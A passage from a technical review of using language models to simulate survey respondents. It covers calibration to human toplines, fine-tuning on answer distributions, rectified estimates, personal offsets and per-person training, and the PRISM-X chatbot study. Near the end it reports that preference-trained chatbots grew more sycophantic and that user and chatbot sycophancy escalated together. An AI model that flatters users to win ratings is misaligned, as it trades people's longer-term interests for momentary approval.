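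Longer prompts do not explain the improvement. Personas with invented hobbies and routines instead of political traits had an error of 2.10, compared with 1.65 for drawn traits in the same case. It is less clear how much the language model contributes. The researchers also skipped the written traits and used the drawn numbers to shift the answers of ordinary demographic personas directly. This lowered the error to 1.74 with Qwen, nearly as good as the full method, but barely helped with Gemma (2.46), so Gemma did need to read the traits and work out what they implied.

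The results were mixed for GPT-6.1 Sol, where sharpening is impossible because the model's probabilities are not available. Drawn traits gave the lowest error when Bang and colleagues matched the answers to percentages for the whole sample (2.47, against 3.91 for the best alternative). When they used party crosstabs, another method had a lower error (1.91, against 2.22 for drawn traits). Gemma's simulated people were too consistent, crossing the midpoint in only 0.4% of cases, far less often than real people.

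The personas' reactions to news stories also remained exaggerated. Reading a story about an issue such as crime or health care shifted real people's views on spending by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Qwen's demographic personas shifted by 0.64, and its personas with drawn traits shifted by 0.39 to 0.48.

All three surveys concern American politics, where party divides opinion more than anything else. The method also needs a sentence about each issue, because a stated departure on taxes does not carry over to issues the persona doesn't mention. To simulate tastes in toothpaste, a researcher would have to choose suitable traits and decide how widely to vary them. In a homogeneous sample, most of the stable variation would then reflect those choices.

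Randomly drawn traits are useful for creating a plausible population, such as for testing a questionnaire or an analysis before collecting real data, but they cannot predict what a specific person thinks. The example persona has the demographics of a real participant, but its conservative view on taxes was drawn at random, and the participant may hold the opposite view. Across many people, the expected correlation between such draws and real departures from the party line is zero. If the toothpaste firm drew a stable preference for mint or cinnamon for each of its 200 students, it could get a realistic number of mint lovers, but it would not know which students they were.

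## Calibrating simulated groups with human survey data

Drawing traits at random can give a simulated student body a realistic number of mint lovers only if the researcher has survey data from people to show what that number should be. Researchers can use this data to adjust the simulated answers, train the model before it answers, or correct an estimate afterwards.

### Matching published percentages

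Besides crosstabs, polling organisations publish toplines, the answer percentages for the whole sample. Bang and colleagues matched simulated answers to both. Suppose the simulated answers to a five-point item bunch in the middle:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Human topline | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% |

The method sorts the simulated answers from lowest to highest and reassigns them in that order to match the human percentages. The lowest 10%, which are all the simulated 2s, become 1s. The next 20%, a third of the simulated 3s, become 2s. Half of the simulated 3s stay 3s, and the remaining sixth become 4s. The simulated 4s are split equally between 4 and 5. The resulting percentages match the human topline exactly. Statisticians call such a map monotone because it preserves the order of the answers.

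The topline does not show which 3s should become 2s, so the map assigns new answers at random, using the same probabilities for everyone who answered 3. If all 200 students in a sample had answered 3, the map could still reproduce the human percentages, but each student's new answer would be drawn at random from the same distribution, and test-retest reliability would be zero.

The map also handles one item at a time, and toplines contain no information about which opinions go together. On the policy survey, matching them lowered the correlations between unrelated issues only from 1.73 to 1.54 times the human level for Qwen3.8, and from 2.80 to 2.43 times for Gemma 4. Using a separate map for each party removed the exaggerated gap between the parties and lowered the correlations to 1.21 times the human level for Qwen and 2.03 times for Gemma. Bang and colleagues also drew every answer at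 random from the party's published percentages, without a language model. These random draws had a correlation error of 1.97, lower than the 2.64 of Gemma's calibrated demographic personas, but only 13% of human reliability.

Tests of whole answer patterns lead to a similar conclusion. Correcting the language models' answer frequencies on each question narrowed the coverage gap that Kumagae and Kaneko measured, but a simple statistical model had a smaller gap. It sorts people into two types and draws each answer independently from the percentages for that type. Its gap was 1.11 on the World Values Survey and 1.14 on ANES, compared with at least 1.13 and 1.18 for the corrected language models.

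Matching toplines can't improve an estimate of the percentages themselves, because toplines exist only for questions that someone has already asked, but it is useful for studying something the survey did not cover. When Bang and colleagues tested reactions to news stories, they fitted the map to simulated people who had read no story and applied it unchanged to those who had, so the calibration could not create or remove an effect.

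### Training on answer distributions

For a new question, a researcher needs a model to predict the topline, and the simplest approach is to ask it for the percentages directly. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared several ways of steering a model towards a group and of having it express a distribution. It found that models describe a group's opinions more accurately than they simulate them.

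Training can improve these predictions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP from 3,362 survey questions. Each training prompt names a group, such as people who live in the South of the United States, and asks a multiple-choice question. The model assigns a probability to each answer letter, and training moves these probabilities towards the group's real percentages. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

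KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the real share of answer i and qᵢ the predicted share. KL is zero only for a perfect match, and it rises steeply when the model gives a common answer a low probability. For a group that splits 60 to 40, a prediction of 70 to 30 costs 0.02 and a prediction of 98 to 2 costs 0.90. The preference training that Shi and Haupt used on philosophers pushes a model towards the second prediction.

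Suh and colleagues trained on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's panel, answered by 22 groups. They tested on Pew surveys left out of training and on the General Social Survey. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the real ones.

| | New Pew questions | General Social Survey |
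|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all answers | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training reduced the distance by 32% and 40%, but the remaining error is still about three times what sampling people would produce.

The improvement extended to groups that were not in the training data. For a small Llama 2 model, training closed about 45% of the gap between prompting and the human benchmark for age groups, which the training data did not include, compared with 47% for the groups it did include. The model might have just become better at predicting Americans in general, so Suh and colleagues also compared its predictions for each level of education with real answers from people at every level. After training, predictions tended to be closest to the answers of people with the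 same or a similar education, even though the training data covered only two of the six levels. The untrained model did not show this pattern.

Additional training data brings diminishing returns. A quarter of the training questions produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that one model would need 25 times as much data to reduce its distance to 0.07. They also do not establish how well the method works for people described by several traits at once, though people in a homogeneous sample usually share several traits.

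Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, applied similar training to countries in the World Values Survey. They also checked how much the model relied on the country by replacing its name with a random one. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the average similarity to the real distributions, where 1 is a perfect match, was:

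| | Right country named | Random country named |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| After training | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement appeared even with the wrong country in the prompt. The model had mainly learned how people anywhere tend to split on such questions, and much less about how countries differ. It did better on familiar questions about African countries missing from the training data (0.88) than on new questions about familiar countries (0.78), probably because the answers from 46 other countries are a good guide to how people elsewhere answer the same question. The answers of all the models, trained or not, varied less between countries than people's answers did.

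Training a separate model for every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, six age bands and 60 countries make 720 profiles but only 68 traits. In *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) present PARADE, a method that trains one small add-on per trait. They first train a shared add-on on randomly chosen valid answers, so the model can learn the answer format but no opinions. They then train the trait add-ons on real answers, switching on every add-on that applies to the respondent. To simulate Japanese women in their thirties, they add up the three relevant add-ons and the shared one. The training data must include each trait, but need not include anyone with all three.

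The argument for adding traits together works best when each trait multiplies the odds of an answer by a fixed factor. If being a woman multiplies the odds by 1.5 and living in Japan doubles them, women in Japan should have three times the original odds. This assumption fails for a trait that matters only in some countries, though training the add-ons together may correct some of the error.

On the World Values Survey, PARADE's KL divergence was up to 52.8% lower than the strongest competing method's. With Llama 3.1, the distance between predicted and real distributions was 0.172 for PARADE and 0.288 for ordinary fine-tuning. The share of individual answers predicted correctly was nearly the same, at 48.4% and 48.1%.

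### Correcting the estimate

A third approach, rectification, leaves the simulated answers as they are and corrects the average calculated from them. The researcher simulates a large pool of people, surveys a small sample of real ones, and simulates those too:

rectified mean = average simulated answer in the pool + average of (human − simulated) in the human sample.

Suppose a model rates the new toothpaste 10 points too high for everyone. The public's true average is 50, and the simulated average for 10,000 people is 60. The firm then surveys 200 people. Their real ratings average 49.3, and their simulated ratings average 59.5. Adding the average gap of −10.2 to 60 gives a rectified mean of 49.8. The sample has slightly too many people from the less enthusiastic group, which lowers both its real and simulated averages. The rectified mean is closer to the truth than the sample's real average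 because it uses the simulated ratings to correct for this imbalance.

When the simulated answers are poor, this correction can add more noise than it removes. Researchers therefore multiply every simulated answer ŷ by a weight λ between 0 and 1:

rectified mean = λ × (average ŷ in the pool) + average of (y − λŷ) in the human sample,

where y is the human answer. At λ = 0 the formula ignores the model and gives the human average. At λ = 1 it is the simple version above.

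The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however bad the model is, if the pool and the human sample come from the same population. It adds the model's average over the pool and subtracts the model's average over the human sample, so the two terms cancel on average and leave the true human mean. At worst, a useless model makes the estimate less precise, and it has no effect if λ is zero.

### What the correction is worth in a narrow sample

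Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, set out how much precision the model can add. With n human answers and a very large pool, the variance of the rectified mean is Var(y − λŷ)/n. The weight that minimises it is the slope from a regression of the human answers on the simulated ones. As long as this slope lies between 0 and 1, the variance becomes

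Var(y)(1 − ρ²)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated answers. The human average alone has a variance of Var(y)/n, so the correction makes the human sample worth 1/(1 − ρ²) times its size.

For the toothpaste predictor that knows every group's average, ρ was 0.45 among the public and 0.16 among students at one university. With 200 human answers, the results are:

| | Public | Students |
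|---|---|---|
| Variance of the ratings | 100 | 82 |
| Variance left after correction | 80 | 80 |
| Standard error, human answers only | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Standard error, rectified mean | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Human answers needed for the same precision without a model | 250 | 205 |

The gain is 25% for the public and under 3% for the students. The rectified mean is equally precise in both cases, because the within-group variance of 80 remains in each. The human average was already nearly that precise for the students, so the model could remove little variance.

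More realistic variation in the simulated answers can reduce the gain, so a silicon sample with the right spread is not the best input for this purpose. Drawing each rating at random from the group's distribution lowers ρ among the public to 0.20 and the gain to 4%. Averaging ten draws for each person raises the gain to 17%.

The size of the model's error matters less than whether the error is the same for everyone. A model that is always 10 points too high is easy to correct, while one that predicts the true average for everybody contributes nothing to the correction. Noise in the human answers also limits how much a model can help. On the repeated Twin-2K-500 items, 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable, so even a perfect predictor of the stable part would only make a sample as informative as one about 2.6 times as large.

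### Gains in real surveys

Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the method on GPT-4o's predictions for Twin-2K-500 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's predictions for the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. The best weight was zero for 26 of 68 questions in the first dataset and 40 of 133 in the second. With the same number of human respondents for each question, the correction reduced the mean squared error by only 3.6% in the first dataset and 1.5% in the second.

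Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduced error further by surveying more people on the questions where simulation helps least. If all questions cost the same and matter equally, the ideal number of people for a question is proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after correction. A question with four times the remaining variance should therefore get twice as many people. Nobody knows this variance before a survey, so they predicted it from the wording of the questions, using earlier surveys with both human and simulated answers. The total reduction in error rose to 11.4% and 10.5%, enough to save about one human answer in ten.

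Krsteski and colleagues compared four ways of simulating answers, before and after correction with 100 human answers. Besides the dietary survey, they used two Pew questions, one on whether people live better than their parents did at the same age and one on whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The models were small or inexpensive ones. The table averages the three questions:

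| Simulation method | Error before correction | Error after correction | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic persona | 56% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Persona based on earlier answers | 51% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Training on earlier waves of the survey | 35% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Training on SubPOP | 86% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

The large fall in error comes mostly from the 100 people's answers. The average weight on the simulated answers was 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to plain human averages. Depending on the question and method, adding the simulated answers was equivalent to adding between one and 14 respondents per hundred. Fixing the weight at 1 reduced the effective size of the human sample by 32% to 43% on average.

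### A human sample from the wrong population

Rectification stays unbiased only if the people surveyed represent the population of interest. If they don't, the expected error of the estimate is

average of (y − λŷ) among the kind of people surveyed − average of (y − λŷ) in the target population.

Suppose the firm wants to know the public's average but surveys only students. The public's true average is still 50 and the simulated one 60. Students like the toothpaste more, with a real average of 58 and a simulated one of 66. The gap among students is therefore −8 instead of −10, and with λ = 1 the estimate is 52. Surveying more students would reduce the standard error but not the 2-point bias.

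An error of two points may be tolerable, but the error can be larger. If the students share every trait in the persona and the model gives them all the same rating, the usual rule sets λ to zero, and the estimate for the public becomes the students' average of 58. The firm could set λ to 1 by hand, but it would then have to assume that the model's error is the same for students and everyone else, which it cannot confirm with data from students alone.

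The safest remedy is to draw the human sample at random from the target population. If the firm only wants to know about students, it can use a student sample, but the simulated pool must also consist of students.

Even with a representative sample, applying a single correction to everyone can harm some groups. In the dietary survey, Krsteski and colleagues shifted all of a trained model's answers so that their average matched the corrected overall average. The error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men and also fell in five other groups they checked, but it rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. They warn that when the human sample is small or unrepresentative, the correction may follow the majority and leave minorities worse off.

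### Dividing human answers between training and correction

A researcher with a limited number of human answers can use them to train the model or to correct its estimates. Krsteski and colleagues tried several ways of dividing 1,000 answers from the dietary survey. The error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction. Using more for training tended to make the estimates more precise but less accurate, and the results became less predictable. They recommend using most of the answers for correction, or all of them for training if the aim is a model that can answer follow-up questions.

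The 
answers used to train a model must not also be used to correct it. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with data from a South Korean survey in May 2020, in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers used 74 of these people as a pilot sample and simulated the rest. A model trained on the pilot sample rated the false claims 1.57 on average, compared with 2.04 among people. Correcting it with the same 74 people raised its average only to 1.58. A trained model can memorise the pilot answers, so it seems to make almost no errors on them, and the correction has no errors to measure.

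For models without such training, the correction helped only when the original error was large. It moved one estimate for the false claims from 1.77 to 2.12 and another, which had been nearly right, from 2.02 to 2.11. All four corrected estimates were 2.11 or 2.12. The correction probably replaced the models' different errors with the sampling error of the same 74 people.

Choi and colleagues also scored each method at three levels. They summarised every person by a discernment score, the average rating of the true claims minus that of the false ones. Structural fidelity measures whether discernment relates to 12 traits, such as age or faith in intuition, as it does among people (1 is perfect). The other two columns cover distributional and individual fidelity:

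| Method | Structural fidelity | Distance between distributions | Correlation across individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt with one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| One claim at a time, plus pilot examples | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Training, answers as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Training, answers from an added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

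The last method, which reads the answer from a small classifier attached to the model, scored best. Its lead over prompting with one claim at a time is clear only for the distributions, and each result comes from one training run and one pilot sample. A correlation of 0.37 explains only 14% of the variation between people.

This correlation was nearly the same among men and women, but fell to 0.29 among independents, 0.22 among liberals and 0.17 among conservatives. The average error for individuals was between 0.59 and 0.65 in these political groups, compared with 0.61 overall. Range restriction could explain only part of this pattern, because the distance between simulated and real distributions was also larger inside each political group than overall. Errors in different groups therefore partly cancelled out in the overall figure. Structural fidelity fell to 0.40 among conservatives, but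 the sample had only 215 of them, so the true value could lie anywhere from 0.00 to 0.65.

### Learning a correction from other questions

Rectification needs human answers to the question at hand. *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing* (Jiang and Liu, 2026) instead presents a correction learned from other questions. Most surveys record one answer per person per question, but researchers can query a model repeatedly. Jiang and Liu therefore collect many simulated answers and feed them and the question's wording into a small network that predicts the human answer. The language model stays unchanged.

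Keeping all the answers preserves information that an average would lose. For example, every simulated person might answer 3 to one question, while half answer 1 and half answer 5 to another. Both questions have an average of 3, but the network can learn to correct the two cases differently.

Jiang and Liu tested this on Twin-2K-500, on Pew opinion questions and on multiple-choice maths questions for school pupils. The table shows the average error in predicting a question's human average, as a percentage of the answer scale:

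| Prediction based on | Twin-2K-500 | Pew opinions | Maths questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 GPT-4o answers, uncorrected | 13.7% | 15.5% | 20.6% |
| Network with the wording only | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Network with the wording and the average | 10.6% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Network with the wording and all 50 answers | 6.7% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

The simulated answers clearly helped here, although the Twin-2K-500 result rests on a test set of about 21 questions.

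Individual answers were harder to correct. For these, the network also received a description of the person and one answer from each of eight models. The error fell from 23.6% to 15.5% on Twin-2K-500 and from 22.3% to 15.7% on the Pew questions. A network given no simulated answers had errors of 18.2% and 17.1%, so most of the improvement came from the human data. Jiang and Liu split the data at random by person and question, so the network had usually been trained on other people's answers to the same question and could learn something close to their average. The largest improvement was on the maths questions, where each target was the average answer of pupils with the same profile rather than one pupil's answer.

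## Calibrating predictions to one person

A correction learned from other people's answers is the same for everyone with the same description. To adjust predictions for one person, a researcher needs some of that person's own answers. The simplest way to use those answers is to check whether the person tends to give higher or lower ratings than others.

### A personal offset

Suppose Ana has already rated ten products for the toothpaste firm, and her ratings averaged 10 points above the item means. Adding 10 points to every future prediction for her would go too far, because the ten products may have included a few that she happens to love. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which multiplies her average deviation by a weight between 0 and 1:

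w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/k).

Here k is the number of answers, τ² is the variance of the person signal, and σ² is the variance of everything else in a single deviation. As k grows, w approaches 1.

On the repeated Twin-2K-500 items, the person signal made up 6.4% of the variance in deviations, so scaling the total variance to 100 gives a τ² of 6.4 and a σ² of 93.6. σ² includes the person-by-item signal as well as noise, because a special liking for one product doesn't help predict the answer for the next. With ten answers, w is 6.4 / (6.4 + 9.36), or about 0.41, and Ana's offset shrinks from 10 points to 4.1.

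The offset explains w × τ² percent of the variance in deviations:

| Answers from the person | Weight w | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.77 | 5.0% |
| 200 | 0.93 | 6.0% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 6.4% |

Shrinkage matters most when a person has given few answers. Without it, using an offset based on ten answers would produce a squared error about 3% larger than predicting the item mean for everyone. The two errors would be equal at 15 answers.

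An offset can explain at most 6.4% of the variance, however many answers it is based on, because it captures only the person signal. Just one earlier answer from Ana to the same question would explain about 37% (0.612 squared). An answer to a related question would explain 9% if deviations on the two questions correlate at 0.3. Calibration questions should therefore be as close as possible to the question of interest.

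In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) tested shrunken offsets on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. The initial predictions came from a reward model, which scores responses by how much people are expected to like them. Raj then fitted an offset and a slope for each of 1,394 people. The slope is how many points a person's rating rises when the model's score rises by one.

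| Correction to the reward model's scores | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| Same offset and slope for everyone | 25.5 |
| Personal offset and slope, no shrinkage | 23.7 |
| Personal offset and slope, with shrinkage | 23.3 |

On PRISM, the shrunken personal correction reduced the error by 8.6% compared with the common correction, and the offset alone reduced it by 7.5%. A 7.5% lower error corresponds to a squared error about 14% lower, which is more than an offset could achieve on the Twin-2K-500 items. This is probably because every item in PRISM is a chatbot response. Someone who is easily pleased by chatbots will tend to rate all of these items higher, which is a person signal. In a survey that covers many subjects, the same trait would affect only some of the items, so it would be a person-by-item signal.

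The method needed about five ratings per person to beat the common correction, and with three it did worse. Predictions also got worse for 28.1% of people. Demographic traits could not replace the personal ratings. Of the six traits Raj checked, only gender had a statistically significant relation to the offsets, and it explained 1.8% of their variance.

Adjusting a person's predicted ratings with a personal offset and a positive slope doesn't change their order, so it doesn't help a firm predict which of two toothpastes Ana would buy. The reward model picked the preferred response in 68.3% of pairs both before and after Raj's correction.

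### Examples in the prompt

A language model can also look for more specific patterns in a person's earlier answers if the prompt includes them as examples. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, tried this on a fairly homogeneous sample of 321 first-year high-school students in Japan. The students answered biology questions, received feedback written by a language model, and rated it on a three-point scale for six criteria, such as clarity. Six models then predicted the ratings.

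Without examples of a student's evaluations, the rank correlation between predicted and real ratings was around 0.1 for many of the models. It rose for every model when the prompt included six of the same student's evaluations of other feedback. The highest value was 0.479, for Gemini 3.5 Flash with a prompt that also described the student's personality.

Some of that gain may come only from learning how high or low each student tends to rate. The correlation pools ratings from all students, so a model scores better just by predicting high ratings for a student who gives top marks to everything. Comparing the models with a baseline that always predicts the student's average rating would show how much more they had learned.

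Examples were less useful for predicting what the students liked as a group. Larger models often ranked the types of feedback no better with examples than without them, and sometimes worse. Personality descriptions also had inconsistent effects. In a test without examples, they raised the group-level rank correlation from 0.43 to 0.71 for Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

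When a person has answered many questions, a program can select the most relevant answers for the prompt. In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a person's profile, then added that person's answers to the five most relevant earlier questions. The added answers raised the share of correct predictions by 4 to 12 percentage points across four Pew surveys and the General Social Survey.

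Written comments can also help. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) added people's own reviews of films or books to their past ratings. This improved the average rank correlation in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, and reduced the error in 21 of them.

A model might get these gains without understanding the person. Similarly worded questions tend to get similar answers, so it could find the closest earlier question and repeat the answer. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, compared three models with simple programs that do roughly this, using two surveys of attitudes to automated and light electric vehicles. The models were mostly more accurate, but their accuracy fell when fewer answers were known, and in one survey it dropped to the level of the simple programs. With few known answers, a language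 model may therefore predict little better than a program that compares wording.

### Regression on other people's answers

An example in the prompt shows what Ana thinks of menthol sweets, but not whether people who like menthol sweets also like mint toothpaste. A language model has to estimate that link from its training. A regression can measure the link if other people have rated both products.

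Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, which predicts a person's deviation on an item as a weighted sum of facts from that person's record. It chooses the weights b to minimise

Σ (actual deviation − predicted deviation)² + λ Σ b².

The last term penalises large weights. Like shrinking an offset, this limits overfitting to chance patterns, a serious risk when each record holds hundreds of facts. Ahn and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each item and tested each one on people left out of the fitting.

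| De-meaned R² | Language model | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 4.44% | 9.00% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.28% | 15.35% |

Both methods used the same personal records, but the regression also had other people's answers to the question. Even the regression explained only 15.35%, about a quarter of the 61.2% that a perfect predictor could explain.

Regression suits a firm that has records on all its customers and can put a new question to some of them. The firm could fit a regression to their answers and use it to predict everyone else's. The sample does not need to be demographically varied, since tastes can be linked even among people of the same age and income. But the Twin-2K-500 data cover about 2,000 people, and a regression fitted to 100 students would probably do much worse. Regression also cannot predict answers to a question that nobody has answered yet.

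### Training one model on many people

Fine-tuning might combine the advantages of both methods by letting a language model learn from other people's answers and apply what it learns to new questions. Training on a group's answer percentages cannot do this, because the percentages do not show who gave which answer. Two teams instead trained models on individual answers paired with personas, and Ahn and colleagues compared the trained models with the versions without fine-tuning.

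In the Megastudy, the typical SD ratio rose from 0.63 to 0.93, so the simulated answers became almost as varied as the human ones. Yet the model became worse at predicting individuals, and so did the one trained for Twin-2K-500:

| | Megastudy, before | Megastudy, after | Twin-2K-500, before | Twin-2K-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal recovered (share of variance in deviations) | 4.3% | 1.7% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
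| Correlation between simulated and human item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error in item means (points out of 100) | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

The extra variation in the Megastudy answers was mostly assigned to the wrong people. But this result comes from only two models, and the Twin-2K-500 model was only lightly trained, on 500 people. A much larger effort trained Qwen models on 170 social science experiments from SocSci210. One version reached a de-meaned R² of 7.57% on those experiments but only 0.73% on 40 others. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, scored 1.77% on the same 40. The Qwen model had learned about particular experiments, and little of that carried over to new questions and people.

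In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to predict how individuals would rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. The data contained about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 people. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number, or both.

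Demographic traits somewhat improved the predictions on new texts rated by people from the training data, and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding the traits to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. On ratings by new people, neither the traits nor the ID numbers gave the model any real advantage over the version given only the text.

If the model had learned how, say, older women rate offensive posts, the traits should have helped with new people too. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using unusual combinations of traits to recognise individuals, so they compared raters who had a unique combination with raters who had a very common one. The traits helped most for raters with a unique combination and made no consistent difference for the others. A homogeneous sample consists mainly of people with common combinations, so training on demographics would help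 little, though training on ID numbers could still help.

ID numbers also helped the model predict how ratings would divide on contentious texts, so a model can use individuals' ratings to learn some of the variation that demographic personas miss. This takes a fair number of ratings per person, which averaged 41 to 50 in four of the five tasks and about 350 in the safety task. The study covers only American raters and four traits, and other traits might generalise better.

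### A small add-on for each person

Another approach gives each person a few trainable numbers of their own. Aplaud first trains a shared add-on on everybody's answers. A standard decomposition then splits the add-on into separate directions in which it can change the model's behaviour. Apart from scaling and a small extra correction, the model's weights for person u are

W_u = W₀ + U(Σ + C_u)Vᵀ.

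W₀ is the original model, U and V contain the shared directions, and Σ gives the strength of each. Only C_u is specific to the person. It strengthens, weakens or mixes the shared directions, so 20 to 40 answers are enough to train it, in one or two minutes on a single processor. The compact version, Aplaud+, stores about 96,000 numbers per person in each layer of the model, including the extra correction. An earlier method that gave each person a full add-on needed 5.2 million.

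The table shows the percentage of answers each method predicted correctly. The two trained methods use Mistral 7B, a small open model. The third column shows the best of five ways to train a single model for everyone, which makes shared training look slightly better than it is.

| Survey | GPT-5, profile only | GPT-5, profile and five answers | Shared training | Aplaud+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and leadership | 53.9 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 68.8 |
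| Trust in science | 61.7 | 70.0 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| Family and relationships | 49.5 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 65.4 |
| Economic inequality | 45.7 | 52.1 | 47.1 | 49.9 |
| General Social Survey | 46.9 | 51.1 | 56.5 | 46.1 |

The personal add-ons scored about 3 to 5 points higher than shared training on the first four surveys, but ten points lower on the General Social Survey. Much of the apparent gain from personalisation over GPT-5 therefore comes from learning how people in general answer these surveys.

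### Personal training judged by real people

Predicting a stored answer is one test of personalisation. Another is to let people use a personalised model and see whether they prefer it. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited participants in the 2023 PRISM study back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked with four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which:

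- The base model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in its ordinary assistant version.
- The pooled model was the same model after training on the preferences of all PRISM participants together.
- The personal model had similar training but also learned a short code for each participant, equivalent to ten extra words at the start of every prompt.
- The prompted model received a description of the participant in plain language, either demographic facts alone or those facts with a summary of earlier preferences. It had 8 or 70 billion parameters.

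Each person's code is a weighted mix of components that all participants share, so training has to fit only a few weights per person. The original study collected about 46 ratings from each participant.

Participants first typed a message and chose the best of four replies. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes and rated each one from 0 to 100. They did this in four areas, including emotional wellbeing, which was not part of the original study.

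| Chatbot | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with the base model | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on preferences clearly helped, and the benefit extended to emotional wellbeing. But about three quarters of the gain in ratings came from pooled training. Personal training added 1.5 points, a small but statistically significant gain, and did not significantly change which chatbot people ranked first at the end. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personal, because what people ask about reveals something about their tastes and a pooled model can learn which style suits which question.

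The two trained models also wrote longer replies, which people preferred. Each additional 100 characters in the first reply multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.57. After adjustment for length, the personal model kept a significant advantage over the base model, while most of the prompted model's disadvantage disappeared. The prompted models were small by current standards, so the result does not show that prompting would fail with a leading model.

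Training also made the chatbots act more sycophantically and more like a friend, by about half a point on ten-point scales. People rewarded both traits. A model calibrated to someone's immediate ratings may therefore learn what pleases that person in a short conversation, which is not always what helps them over months of use.

### The same experiment with simulated users

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in the role of each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic traits and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. In one version, the simulated user read the real participant's four conversations and ranked them. In the other, it held four conversations of its own before ranking.

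The simulated users reproduced the overall popularity of the four chatbots well, with estimates that correlated at 0.98 or higher with the human ones. However, a high correlation is easy to get across only four averages. The version that read real conversations also put the pooled model ahead of the personal one, reversing the result the experiment was mainly designed to test.

The simulated users were much worse at predicting individual people. The table uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of chatbots, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they disagree on all of them. The last row compares people's rankings with the ratings they gave in the same session.

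| | Kendall's tau | Favourite predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
| Simulated user, reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 69% |

Guessing that every person's favourite was the personal model would probably have been right about a third of the time, judging by the odds that Kirk and colleagues report. Simulated users who held their own conversations were no more accurate.

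One cause is position bias. These simulated users ranked the chatbot that came first in the prompt as the best 45% of the time and the last one only 7% of the time, whereas people slightly favored the last position. Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the order, so the bias largely cancelled out in the averages, but it still distorted many individual rankings.

In conversation, simulated users drifted towards general policy debates such as universal basic income, while real people also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated users resembled one another far more than the participants did, most of all when they discussed emotional wellbeing. They were also much more sycophantic, scoring 3.4 out of 10 compared with 1.2 for people.

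In real conversations, the user's sycophancy and the chatbot's reinforced each other from one message to the next. In simulated conversations, the chatbot became less sycophantic after the user became more sycophantic. A developer who tested only with simulated users would miss this escalation. GPT-4o is an old model, and simulators trained on human behaviour may do better, but developers often evaluate personalisation methods on simple simulated users like these.

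### Reward models with personal weights

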